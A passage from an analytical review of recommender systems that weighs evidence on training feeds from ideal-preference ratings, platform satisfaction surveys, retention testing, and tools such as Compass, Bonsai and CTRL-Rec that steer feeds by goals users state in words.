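Moving from the actual-preference article to the ideal-preference one therefore gains about 3.3 points of ideal preference for each point of actual preference lost. Suppose a platform cares about both and gives actual preference a weight of w and ideal preference a weight of 1 − w. The move changes the value of the recommendation by

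14.76(1 − w) − 4.44w

which is positive as long as w is below 14.76 / 19.20, or about 0.77. Even a platform that cared three times as much about what people want now as about what they would ideally want would do slightly better with the ideal-preference article.

This calculation assumes that a point on one scale is worth the same as a point on the other, which may not be true. The estimated loss is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 8 points. The exchange rate applies to ten articles that the researchers chose because they evoked gaps, including one with personal finance tips and one that revealed a paternity scandal. Many stories in an ordinary feed, such as a local election result or a football report, may evoke hardly any gap, in which case the choice of label would make little difference.

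Khambatta and colleagues expect larger effects from a company with more data and better models. That seems plausible, but the loss could grow along with the gain, because a better model of actual preferences would be better at finding the article each person can't resist.

### Were the readers better off?

The claim in the paper's title depends on what people said about themselves. Before reading, those given an ideal-preference article gave ratings 0.69 points higher than the others when asked whether the recommendation would make them better off. After reading, their ratings were 0.71 points higher when asked whether the article had made them better off. The difference may have hardly changed because they were good at forecasting the benefit. Or they may have decided from the headline that an article on personal finance is good for people, and given the same answer twice.

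If so, the measured benefit and the training label may share a bias. People who believe that serious articles are good for them will give such articles high ideal ratings, and a recommender that learns from these ratings will pick serious articles. New readers who hold the same belief could then say that the articles made them better off even if they learned nothing useful. The study did not check, for instance, whether readers of the finance tips later saved more.

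The enjoyment ratings count against the simplest version of this objection. Readers reported enjoying the ideal-preference articles less, so they were not just giving high marks to anything respectable. But people often think that what is good for them is rather dull, and the lower ratings could also reflect that belief.

Requiring everyone to read the article also kept the researchers from comparing the 52 percent who chose to read one kind of article with the 40 percent who chose to read another, two groups that might be different sorts of people. Whether participants had chosen to read made no significant difference to any of the significant results. The higher ratings therefore don't come only from people who would normally have scrolled past.

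But on a real platform, people benefit only from the articles they open. If 100 people see each recommendation, 52 read the actual-preference article and 40 read the ideal-preference one. The ideal-preference article would have to benefit each reader 30 percent more to produce the same total benefit. Nobody can tell from these ratings whether it does, because a score of 3.91 on a seven-point scale does not represent 22 percent more benefit than a score of 3.20.

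The average effect across all users would also be smaller than the table suggests. For half the people in the training study, both models picked the same article, so the choice of label would not have affected them. With thousands of candidate articles instead of ten, the two models would probably agree less often.

Khambatta and colleagues present the system as a way to help people pursue "their own unique ideals", but the evidence for the "unique" part is thin. In the training study, people gave an average ideal rating of 68.3 to the articles the ideal-preference model picked for them individually, and 65.1 to the single article with the highest average ideal rating. Sending everyone that one article would therefore have come within about three points of the model's result. For actual preferences, tailoring added nearly seven points.

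The main study had no group in which everyone received the same article, chosen for its popularity in ideal ratings. The comparison with random articles is not a substitute, since a sensible editor's choices would also beat random ones. Additional analyses controlled for age, income, politics and news habits, but they show only that the differences between conditions remain after accounting for people's backgrounds, which random assignment had already made likely. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people judge recommendations based on ideal ratings more favourably in several respects, but it does not show how much of this depends on modelling each person's own ideals.

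Giving each person one recommendation also provides little evidence about regular use. A reader might welcome one article on personal finance but tire of them within days. She might also want both the finance tips and the paternity scandal on the same evening, since Kim and colleagues note that people judge a feed partly by its mix.

### Since 2023

There appears to be no direct replication so far. The closest later studies look at how far existing feeds depart from what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking. Compared with a reverse-chronological feed, the ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to other groups, which users said made them feel worse. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes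 a study of the same platform, now called X. The study found that as the algorithm got better at reading people's behaviour, it drifted further from what they cared about.

Both studies support the premise of the 2023 experiment, and they examined a real platform instead of a set of ten articles. But neither repeats the experiment's comparison between recommenders trained on actual and ideal ratings. A replication could run for several weeks, let people skip what they don't want to read, and include a group in which everyone gets the same articles, chosen by an editor.

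## How platforms turn survey answers into a ranking signal

The news recommender built by Khambatta and colleagues needed hundreds of ratings of an article before it could recommend that article to anyone new. A video platform receives too many uploads to collect that many ratings for each one. Instead, it asks a small random sample of users about videos they have just seen and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Researchers call a question about a specific piece of content an item-level survey.

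Such surveys were already common a few years ago. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which used item-level surveys. YouTube has used predicted survey answers since at least 2019. Meta explained in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that it combines predictions based on behaviour with predictions based on survey answers.

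### Who gets the question, and who answers it

Ordinary feedback comes mostly from users who aren't typical. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the engagement, and on most platforms no more than a few percent use controls such as "see less". A survey shown to users at random also reaches people who rarely engage or use these controls.

How random the sample is depends on what triggers the question. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe surveys at Meta that could follow any recommended video, including one the user had skipped. Li, He and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describe a survey that appeared only after someone had watched a video for seven seconds or reached its halfway point (*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in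 Video Recommendation*). This rule ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but videos they swipe away at once hardly ever get a rating.

Answers are scarce because surveys interrupt people and most people ignore them. On the platform that Li and colleagues studied, the question appeared in about 0.5 percent of video views, and fewer than 2 percent of the people who saw it clicked on it. That is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

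The people who answer also differ from those who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. A hundred heavy users answer, 70 of them satisfied, but only 20 light users answer, 6 of them satisfied. The raw satisfaction rate is 76 out of 120, or 63 percent. To correct it, the platform gives each answer a weight:

weight = 1 / (probability of getting the question × probability of answering it)

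Everyone in the example was asked the question, so only the second probability matters. It is 0.1 for heavy users and 0.02 for light users, so each heavy user's answer counts 10 times and each light user's 50 times. The corrected rate is (70 × 10 + 6 × 50) / (100 × 10 + 20 × 50), or 50 percent.

Bakhshi and colleagues estimated the probability of answering from people's age, region, activity and time on the platform. But weighting by these traits can't correct for differences they don't capture. If annoyed light users dismiss the survey more often than contented light users, 50 percent is still too high. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a Google Research paper, addresses this problem in an industrial system that predicts satisfaction from survey answers and combines the result with predictions of engagement.

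### Predicting the missing answers

Before training a model, engineers usually simplify the answers. Bakhshi and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 on their five-point scale as positive and a 1 or 2 as negative. They dropped the 3s because including them made the model worse at telling the two groups apart. The model therefore predicts whether someone would answer positively or negatively about a video.

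The model also needs inputs that exist for every user and video, and these come largely from behaviour. Bakhshi and colleagues used the ranker's existing predictions of likes and other actions, information about the content, and each user's history, including negative feedback. In effect, such a model learns which patterns of behaviour go with a favourable survey answer. It can learn, for example, that people who watch a certain kind of video to the end often rate it badly. But if two people behave alike and differ only in what they wish they watched, the model has little information to distinguish them.

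One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, although better results were possible in some cases. At that level, the predictions account for only 4 percent of the variation in the answers. They can still be useful because a ranker chooses from many candidates. If answers and predictions follow a bell curve, the video with the highest predicted answer out of ten will on average score about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in real answers, compared with about 1.5 if the predictions were perfect.

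### Adding a term to the ranking score

The simplest way to use a survey model is to add its prediction to the ranking score as one more weighted term. For user u and video v,

Score(u, v) = w₁P₁(u, v) + w₂P₂(u, v) + … + wₙPₙ(u, v) + wₛS(u, v)

Each P is the predicted probability of a behaviour such as a like, S is the predicted probability of a good survey answer, and each w is a weight. Cunningham and colleagues note that real rankers often have hundreds more terms and adjustments.

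In this example with invented numbers, a platform gives likes a weight of 2, shares a weight of 5 and watching to the end a weight of 4.

| | Prank video | Bicycle repair video |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a share | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Probability of watching to the end | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| **Score from behaviour alone** | **2.8** | **2.3** |
| Probability of a good survey answer | 0.30 | 0.60 |
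| **Score with a survey weight of 1** | **3.1** | **2.9** |
| **Score with a survey weight of 2** | **3.4** | **3.5** |

The repair video ranks above the prank video once the survey weight exceeds 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67. With any lower weight, the platform can truthfully say it uses survey answers in ranking, even though they don't change the order of these two videos.

Bakhshi and colleagues used a more cautious rule. A video gets a fixed boost if p, its predicted probability of a good answer, is above 0.76. If p is below 0.38, the video loses β(0.38 − p), where β is between 0 and 1. Predictions between these thresholds have no effect. Under this rule, the repair video would get no boost, and the prank would lose at most 0.08 points, far too little to change the order.

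Other systems focus on removing bad experiences. *USM* (2024) uses in-feed surveys to predict and limit these experiences, because positive signals are much more plentiful than negative ones and ranking algorithms tend to give them more weight.

### Meta's survey model for Facebook Reels

In January 2026, Meta described a survey model for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day, Facebook asks users in some randomly chosen viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, then reduces them to two classes.

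Meta's User True Interest Survey model is a small layer on top of the main ranker. It takes the ranker's predictions and some new features as inputs, and estimates the probability that a user is satisfied with a video. Videos with a high estimate get a modest boost in the final ranking, and those with a low one move down. Meta also uses the model earlier in the process, to revise each user's interest profile and find more videos that fit it.

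The new model replaced a set of rules that inferred interests from past engagement. According to the abstract of the paper on the model (Lv, Hogg and colleagues, RecSys *Wednesday Poster Session*, September 2025), such rules are weak because they assign people to predefined clusters of interests based on what they engaged with, which depends on what the ranker had already shown them.

Meta compared the old rules with the new model on three measures:

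| Measure | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: of the videos marked as a match, the share that users also rated a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: of the videos that users rated a match, the share marked as one | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: the share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The 48.3 percent is therefore the precision of the old rules, or how often they were right when they marked a video as a match, not the share of Reels that matched people's interests. The new model's precision is 63.2 percent. Social Media Today reported that "alignment with true user interests" had risen from 48.3 percent to more than 70 percent, but no such rise appears in Meta's post. The article probably compared the old rules' precision with the new model's accuracy.

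If all three measures come from the same set of videos, they imply that users rated about 39 percent of those videos as a match. A rule that classified every video as a mismatch would have been right 61 percent of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The survey model is about ten points more accurate than that, but it still misses a third of the videos that users say match their interests.

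Meta also tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34 percent. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure. The better ratings show that the model's predictions carry over to a live feed. They are weaker evidence that people are better off, because Meta used survey answers both to train the model and to judge it.

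It is unclear how much the survey counts in the final ranking. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists ten of the significant predictions behind Reels, all about behaviour, such as how long someone will watch or whether they will hide a reel. The list is incomplete, so Meta may well still use the survey model.

### Training the ranker itself on the answers

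Li and colleagues use survey answers to change the main ranker instead of adding a term to its score. This is difficult because the ranker learns continuously from so many clicks and watch times that they can easily outweigh a few survey answers.

Their survey asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain" as answers. The method, which they call EASQ, has three parts:

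- A small add-on to the lower layers of the ranker learns only from survey answers. The ranker can use the add-on's output, but training on behaviour can't alter it.
- A separate survey network uses this add-on to score videos. Its training pushes the videos people found satisfying above those they did not.
- An alignment step then trains the main ranker to put such pairs in the same order.

The alignment step adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of responses that people have compared. For a preferred video (+) and a less preferred one (−), the ranker's training reduces the loss

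L = −log σ( β[ (log y⁺ − log y⁻) − (log s⁺ − log s⁻) ] )

Here y is the main ranker's output, s is the survey network's output, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss gets smaller as the main ranker separates the two videos more clearly. It changes the main ranker most where the ranker separates them less clearly than the survey network does. The full training loss is a weighted sum of this loss, the loss for behaviour and the loss for the survey network. When someone opens the app, the platform uses only the main ranker's output, with no separate survey term in the score.

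Li and colleagues first tested EASQ on past data from two parts of the platform, using pairs of videos with different survey answers. They compared it with SAQRec, an earlier method that fills in missing survey answers. EASQ ranked a preferred video first 47.7 percent of the time in one part and 51.1 percent in the other, compared with 46.9 and 48.1 percent for SAQRec. EASQ also did better on nearly all the other measures, and removing the add-on hurt its performance most.

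They then ran a seven-day experiment on 5.1 percent of the main traffic. The changes, compared with the existing ranker, were small:

| Outcome | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Forwarding a video | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

Satisfaction and watch time rose together, which Li and colleagues regard as a sign of lasting value. But they had checked the survey by showing that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less with those they called dissatisfying. This is reasonable evidence that a question measures enjoyment. A good question about ideals could fail the same check, since people often don't act on their ideals. Li and colleagues say that their survey, unlike questionnaires about values,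 measures the immediate experience of the current video.

### What the questions ask

The wording of a survey determines what the ranker learns from it. The table shows how the woman who watches cat videos and wishes she liked poetry might answer survey questions about a cat video and a video of a poet reading.

| Question | Cat video | Poet reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does this match your interests? | A great deal | A little |
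| Was this worth your time? | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Do you want more like this? | Yes tonight, perhaps not in general | Perhaps, if she is thinking of the long run |
| Are you likely to come back for more like this? | Very likely | Unlikely |

None of these questions covers what she would ideally want, which Khambatta and colleagues asked about, or what she wishes she wanted. "Matches your interests" is about her current tastes. If she answers honestly, Meta's model will learn to move the poet down in her feed, so the survey would make it harder for her to develop the taste she wants. "True interest" is a misleading name for what the system finds if she wishes her interests were different, though this is not a flaw in a system for finding people's current interests.

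People answer "worth your time" questions after the fact, so they can more easily express regret. However, participants in the 2024 workshop said this is an easy standard to meet, and that people tend to pick one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. YouTube at one point offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Participants also got significantly different answers when they asked whether people liked a post than when they asked whether it was good for the world.

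How much the questions overlap depends on the topic. For videos about learning, motivation or home repairs, Bakhshi and colleagues found that people's intention to return for similar content correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with "matches your interests" (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, "matches your interests" had the stronger correlation (0.65, compared with 0.51).

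"Want more like this" comes closest to an ideal because it lets people comment on their future feed. In an audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones in their feeds, and found that people did not prefer the political tweets chosen by the engagement-based ranking. When the researchers re-ranked tweets by these stated preferences, the feeds contained less angry, partisan and hostile content. But the new ranking risked reinforcing echo chambers, since someone who asks for fewer hostile posts from the other side may end up with fewer posts of any kind from that side. Many participants in a study by Kim and colleagues wanted political balance, which people can't ask for when the questions are about single posts.

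Researchers can also ask people about their values directly and then look for those values in posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. The users' answers describe their values in general, so they can reflect an ideal that no single post brings to mind.

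### Retention as the final test

A platform could use the same technical process for the question, "How much would you ideally want to watch this?" It could weight the answers, predict them and add them to the score. But platforms usually test a change for a week or two before adopting it, and they judge it largely by whether people use the service more or come back more often.

Bakhshi and colleagues chose their question with this test in mind. They collected about 199,000 answers in 18 countries to three questions: whether a video matched people's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. A model using behaviour and background information was 78 percent accurate at predicting whether someone would return the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised accuracy to 83 percent, while neither of the other answers made a significant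 difference.

This does not contradict Meta's claim that its interest survey improved retention. Survey answers may add little to a forecast of who will return tomorrow and still help a ranker choose videos that bring people back. But the question that best predicted retention is also the furthest from asking about people's ideals, because it asks them to forecast their own behaviour. A woman who resents her Facebook habit can truthfully answer "very likely".

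In a 14-day experiment, ranking by predicted answers to the return question raised sessions per user by 0.03 percent (± 0.026). It also reduced "not interested" feedback by 2.6 percent and reported content by 1.36 percent. Bakhshi and colleagues suggest that user-centred ranking can resolve long-standing trade-offs between growth and responsibility, but acknowledge that two weeks of data do not establish longer-term value for users.

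Longer tests can give different results from short ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of its quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-like, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had recovered by three months and then grew. A company that relied on two-week tests might have rejected changes that its users came to prefer.

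Even a long test can't protect every ideal. Many people want to spend less time on their phones, as the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed. A feed that helped someone visit Facebook three times a week instead of every day would fail on any measure of daily use. Some ideals would pass, such as watching better videos for ten minutes each evening. But a platform that keeps only the changes that raise retention serves people's ideals only when doing so brings them back.

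The same pressure affects the choice of questions. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms experiment with wording to find surveys that correlate with their existing measures of quality, and that they can find an innocuous question to justify a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. This may be a sensible way to reduce misinformation, but it means the company decides in advance which of its users' opinions it wants to hear.

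Using another outcome as the final test would be difficult. Changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for most experiments to detect. Workshop participants had more success with narrow outcomes, such as reducing unwanted contact from strangers to teenagers.

### Inferring value from return visits

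Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), try to infer what people value on reflection from their return visits, without asking them. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they distinguish an impulsive system 1 from a deliberate system 2. They assume that content with lasting value brings people back over a long period, while the pull of content that only satisfies an impulse soon fades.

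In their model, each past interaction raises the rate at which a user returns. In simplified form, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ [ uᵢ · slow(t − tᵢ) + gᵢ · fast(t − tᵢ) ]

where μ is the user's baseline rate, uᵢ is the lasting value of interaction i, gᵢ is its immediate gratification, and the two functions describe how quickly each effect fades. Suppose, for illustration, that the effect of gratification halves every six hours and that of lasting value every ten days. After three days, less than 0.1 percent of the first effect remains, compared with about 81 percent of the second. With enough visits, a platform could estimate the two effects separately and rank content by u alone.

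This approach avoids both nonresponse and the problem of wording, but it assumes that only valuable content has lasting effects. The results of Allcott and colleagues suggest that habits can also bring people back for weeks, and the model could count habit as value. Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, with the difference between value and impulse built into the simulated users.

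Return visits also provide little evidence of aspirations that people have not yet acted on. If the woman with the cat videos has never watched a poet on the platform, her visits don't show that she would like to. A survey could reveal this, but only if it included questions about poetry and about what she would like to want.

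## Feeds steered by goals that users state in words

Users can state a goal in words, for example by typing "more poetry" into a video platform's settings. Unlike a rating of a single video, the goal stays in force until the user changes it, and it applies to videos that haven't been made yet. It can also express an aspiration directly, because a user can ask for poetry without having watched a poet on the platform or already enjoying poetry.

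However, a goal does not specify which videos it covers. If someone asks for more science and fewer game clips, the platform has to decide what to do with a video of a physicist explaining gravity in Minecraft, and how much "more" is. The ten coins in the study by Kim and colleagues settled only how much.

Nor is every typed goal an aspiration. "More football" from a football fan is an ordinary first-order preference.

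### How Compass turns a goal into a feed

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, describe a browser extension that works on top of YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Their example is an invented user, Alice, who wants more scientific fun facts and fewer of the game clips she gets drawn into. Compass handles her goals in four steps:

- **Title and rubric.** Alice types a title, such as "scientific fun facts", and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the title into a rubric of up to five short bullet points describing relevant content. Alice can edit the rubric, and the model may not change bullet points that she wrote.
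- **Matching.** YouTube loads upcoming videos in advance, which gives Compass time to process them. A model writes a description of each video from its title, tags and other details and three still images. Compass then converts the description and the rubric into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. If the similarity is above a threshold, the video counts as a match.
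- **Questions.** When a video falls near the threshold, Compass asks Alice about it. If she says she wants more videos like one on human culture, Compass adds that topic to the rubric.
- **Suggestions.** If Alice watches several game clips and then dislikes one, Compass offers to create an "Avoid" preference for video games. It also suggests goals based on summaries of what she has been watching.

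If fewer than 6 percent of Alice's videos over 48 hours match a "See More" goal, Compass searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's recommender learns from this engagement as if she had watched the videos herself. If the feed is slow to change, Compass inserts a matching video when she next swipes. It deletes videos that match an "Avoid" goal before she sees them.

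With Compass, the recommender still learns from behaviour, which Brown objects to, but Compass supplies the behaviour that Alice might have shown if she had always acted on her goals.

### Ten days on YouTube Shorts

Barua and colleagues tested Compass on 15 people recruited through personal connections and word of mouth. Eight used the full system, and seven used a reduced version that made them manage their goals on a separate page. The reduced version still filtered out unwanted videos and ran one simulation for each new "See More" goal, but people had to press a button to run another. Participants used their version on a computer for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

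| Average per person | Compass | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to existing goals | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Watched videos that matched a "See More" goal | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Watched videos that matched an "Avoid" goal | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Background simulations | 21.5 | 5.9 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for "Avoid" goals. Compass users also felt more in control of their feeds. They gave higher ratings for scrolling with a purpose and for time well spent, but these differences were not significant.

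The percentages for matching videos come from an automatic classifier, not from participants' own judgements of what they watched. The classifier compared each video with a language model's expanded version of each goal. The researchers chose its threshold using 408 goal-video pairs that participants had labelled as relevant or irrelevant after the study. On those pairs, 79 percent of the classifier's matches were correct, and it found 59 percent of the relevant videos. It might do worse on other videos, since the researchers tuned it on these pairs.

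Matching was also less accurate with the expanded goals than with the title alone. For example, the model expanded "lifestyle" to cover sleep hygiene and stress management, so videos on these topics could count as wanted even if the person meant something narrower. Barua and colleagues kept the expansion in Compass because it gives people something concrete to inspect and edit.

The researchers evaluated Compass with much the same matching method that it used to steer the feed. The 49.3 percent figure is therefore good evidence that Compass can move a feed towards a written description, but weaker evidence that people saw what they would choose on reflection, especially as the system had helped them word their goals. The watch-time figures imply that Compass users spent roughly one and a half times as long on a matching video as on a non-matching one. This suggests that they liked the matching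 videos, but it doesn't show that they endorsed watching them.

The two groups were also small and differed from the start. Five of the seven people with the reduced version said they spent at least two hours a day on social media, while none of the eight Compass users did. Participants were assigned to the two versions alternately, not randomly. Heavier users may have feeds that are harder to change, or may pay less attention to settings, so some of the difference could come from the people instead of the software.

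Participants created 154 goals, 106 to see more of something and 48 to avoid something. Most named a topic, such as the Champions League, Minecraft or healthy recipes. A few, such as avoiding "brainrot", might express a wish to be less drawn to something. Barua and colleagues note that participants rarely wrote goals about the pace of their feed or about compulsive use, perhaps because the prompts directed their attention to the video on the screen.

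### Finding the words

Compass lets people start with a title and add detail later. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to get the detail at the start by having a language model interview the user. They argue that custom feeds often disappoint because people don't foresee the choices involved. Someone who asks for funny posts may not have thought about how much sarcasm they want.

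The interviewer asks what the feed is for, which topics belong in it, and then what makes a post good or bad. One participant had asked for unbiased, well-sourced news. After the interview, the description specified news about the United States, a calm tone and a link to a reputable source, with a score of zero for rumours presented as fact. One prompt then filters out irrelevant posts, and another scores the rest. When the researchers combined these steps, posts on unwanted topics could still score highly for their other qualities.

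In their experiment, 400 people first described a feed in their own words. Half then did the interview, and the other half wrote a new description after reading instructions that covered the same points. Everyone compared the feeds produced by their two descriptions, using real posts from the social network Bluesky. Of those who did the interview, 48 percent preferred the resulting feed, 29 percent their original one, and 23 percent were neutral. In the other group, preferences were split almost evenly. Rewriting the description with a list of things to consider was therefore not enough to improve the feed.

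This is much stronger evidence than the Compass study, because the sample was larger and people judged the posts themselves. But they did so only once, immediately after describing what they wanted, so the experiment does not show whether they would still prefer the interview feed a month later.

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) followed people for longer. Its system builds a Bluesky feed from a written description. A language model suggests sources and rules for what to include or limit, which the user can edit. The system then collects posts from the sources, and a model scores each one from 0 to 10 against the rules. The user chooses how much this score, recency and popularity each affect the order of the posts. The user's own clicks and likes have no effect.

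Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Annotators rated 70 percent of a sample of posts as relevant to the users' instructions and said 7 percent should have been excluded. Some participants felt relieved that they could like a post without getting more of the same. One said that, for them, a like or a reply did not mean "I want to see this more".

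Participants also found some wishes hard to put into words, such as a feed that suited their sense of humour, and others uncomfortable to write down. One person wanted fewer posts about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when other people had to live through it. A written goal can therefore omit something a person knows they want.

### Adding a request to the ranking score

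Bonsai uses a large language model to score every post, which would be too slow and expensive for a platform with billions of items. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, propose a cheaper method that also keeps the predictions based on behaviour. For user u, item i and request r, the score is

Score(u, i, r) = Base(u, i) + w · v(u, i, r)

where Base is the ordinary ranking score, v is the predicted satisfaction with the item given the request, and w is the weight of the request. A language model first judges how well many sample items fit many sample requests. The researchers then train two smaller models to approximate these judgements, one that turns the user and request into an embedding and one that does the same for the item. Multiplying the embeddings gives v. The platform can compute the item embeddings in advance, so a new request needs only one new embedding. This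 also makes it practical to search the whole catalogue for suitable items instead of reordering those the recommender has already picked.

Carroll and colleagues trained the system on 220,000 simulated judgements about films. The requests included long-term preferences and aspirations for personal growth. Combining the scores directly worked badly, so they ranked the films once by behaviour and once by fit with the request, then took a weighted average of the two ranks. In their user study, the request had a weight of 0.995. If the weights add up to one, falling 40,000 places in the behaviour ranking counts against a film as much as falling about 200 places in the request ranking. The dataset had some 87,000 films, so behaviour could still help decide the order of the best few hundred matches.

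Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, tried the system for eight minutes and a version with only genre and decade filters for another eight. On seven-point scales, they rated their control at 5.4 with written requests and 4.4 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. They marked about the same share of films as interesting in both versions. The study shows that people liked being able to describe a film they wanted, but that is closer to searching than to setting a standing goal. The system also can't handle requests about the feed as a whole, such as a request to fill half of it with one kind of film.

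In other systems, users choose values from a list instead of writing their own goals. Carroll and colleagues describe work by Akaash Kolluri and others in which people select values such as "knowledge" or "tradition", and a language model reorders their social media posts to match. Choosing from a list is easier than writing, but it only works if the list includes what the user wants.

### Controls on large platforms

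Instagram launched a control called Your Algorithm for Reels, its short videos, in the United States on 10 December 2025. It extended the control to the Explore page on 15 April 2026 and to the main feed on 10 June, according to its updated announcement, *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Users see an AI-generated summary of the topics that shape their recommendations and can type in topics they want to see more or less of. Some recommended posts carry a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to change their preferences.

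The label also briefly explains the recommendation. Brown argues that recommenders should be explainable as well as controllable, because people learn about themselves partly from what others recommend to them, and unexplained recommendations can mislead them. A woman who sees several marathon videos might conclude that she is becoming a runner, when she had only paused on one out of surprise. The label would at least show her which supposed interest led to the video.

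Meta's *User Control* lists Your Algorithm and "Dear Algo" as ways to enter topics of interest. According to BANG Premier's *Instagram to provide users with more control over Reels algorithm*, Dear Algo is the version for Threads, Meta's text-based social network, and people make a request by tagging a post with that phrase. Threads also offers custom feeds for selected topics or people. Search Engine Land reports that users of TikTok's Manage Topics tool choose from general categories such as travel. El Malki and colleagues note that Elon Musk has promised that people on X will be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, X's chatbot.

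Typing a topic into Instagram is simpler than writing a description for Bonsai, but it may also convey less, because "videos that leave me calmer" is not a topic in the way "poetry" is. Instagram's announcement does not specify how much a typed topic counts compared with watch time. If it counts for little, people could have this control and still see much the same feed. El Malki and colleagues warn that such features could become "user agency theatre", which lets companies appear to offer control while keeping their existing algorithms.

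### Why people stop using controls

Cunningham and colleagues reported that few people use controls such as "see less". Social Media Today predicts that few will use Your Algorithm either, and suggests that this is why Instagram can offer it. Instagram's announcement includes no usage figures.

Some people never find the controls, and others forget them. One person with the reduced version of Compass forgot it existed. On average, people in that group pressed the button to realign their feeds fewer than twice, even though their feeds matched their goals less well. Others may give up because the controls seem to do nothing. Barua and colleagues cite Mozilla research that found negative feedback on YouTube had limited effect. Some Bonsai users had similar complaints about the "show less" options on Twitter and Bluesky.

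Describing a feed in ordinary language makes it easier to start, but people still have to keep the feed up to date. Four Bonsai users worked hard to improve their feeds and thought the effort was worthwhile. Five made a few changes and settled for the result. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built another. One participant wanted more control but also wanted to "continue to be lazy".

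Compass tries to solve this problem by putting questions in the feed, and its users made 73 of their 92 refinements while browsing. Only 10 involved editing a title or rubric by hand, and most of the rest involved marking a video as a good or bad example. But people with the reduced version created about as many goals each, so the prompts seem to have helped people maintain their goals rather than state more of them.

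Even with Compass, people swiped past 72 percent of the prompts. They gave usable answers to about a third of the questions about videos the system was unsure of, compared with 9 percent of the notices about matches it was confident in. A platform could therefore save people effort by asking only when their answer is likely to change something. Response rates would probably be lower on a real platform, since participants received $80 and knew they were testing new software.

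### When behaviour pulls the feed back

A goal can also lose its influence while it is still in the settings. Suppose a science video has a behaviour score of 2.0 and gets another 1.0 for matching the user's goal. Its total of 3.0 ranks it above a game clip with a score of 2.5. The user then watches game clips every night for a week, which increases the clip's predicted engagement and raises its score to 3.2. The clip now ranks first, although neither the goal nor its weight has changed.

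The Compass study did not find the kind of drift that the Stanford HAI article described on X. In the group with the reduced version, the share of matching videos rose by about 6 percentage points per session, while in the Compass group it started high and stayed there. If both trends had continued, the two groups would have had equal shares within a few more sessions. The rise may be partly due to people adding goals over time, since each new goal set off a simulation and gave videos another way to count as a match. Ten days may be too short to tell whether feeds drift without constant correction.

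Bonsai prevents this kind of drift by ignoring the user's behaviour, but that loses useful information. For example, one participant went back to the feed of accounts they already followed, because the posts they engaged with most came from there. Several participants wanted to combine stated goals with learned preferences.

Compass is one such combination. It checks whether at least 6 percent of recent videos match each "See More" goal. This partly protects each goal, however many game clips the user watches, while the rest of the feed can still follow the user's behaviour. One participant expected to see much more of what they had asked for, spread evenly across their goals. A higher minimum would come closer to that, but with ten goals, even 6 percent each could fill more than half the feed.

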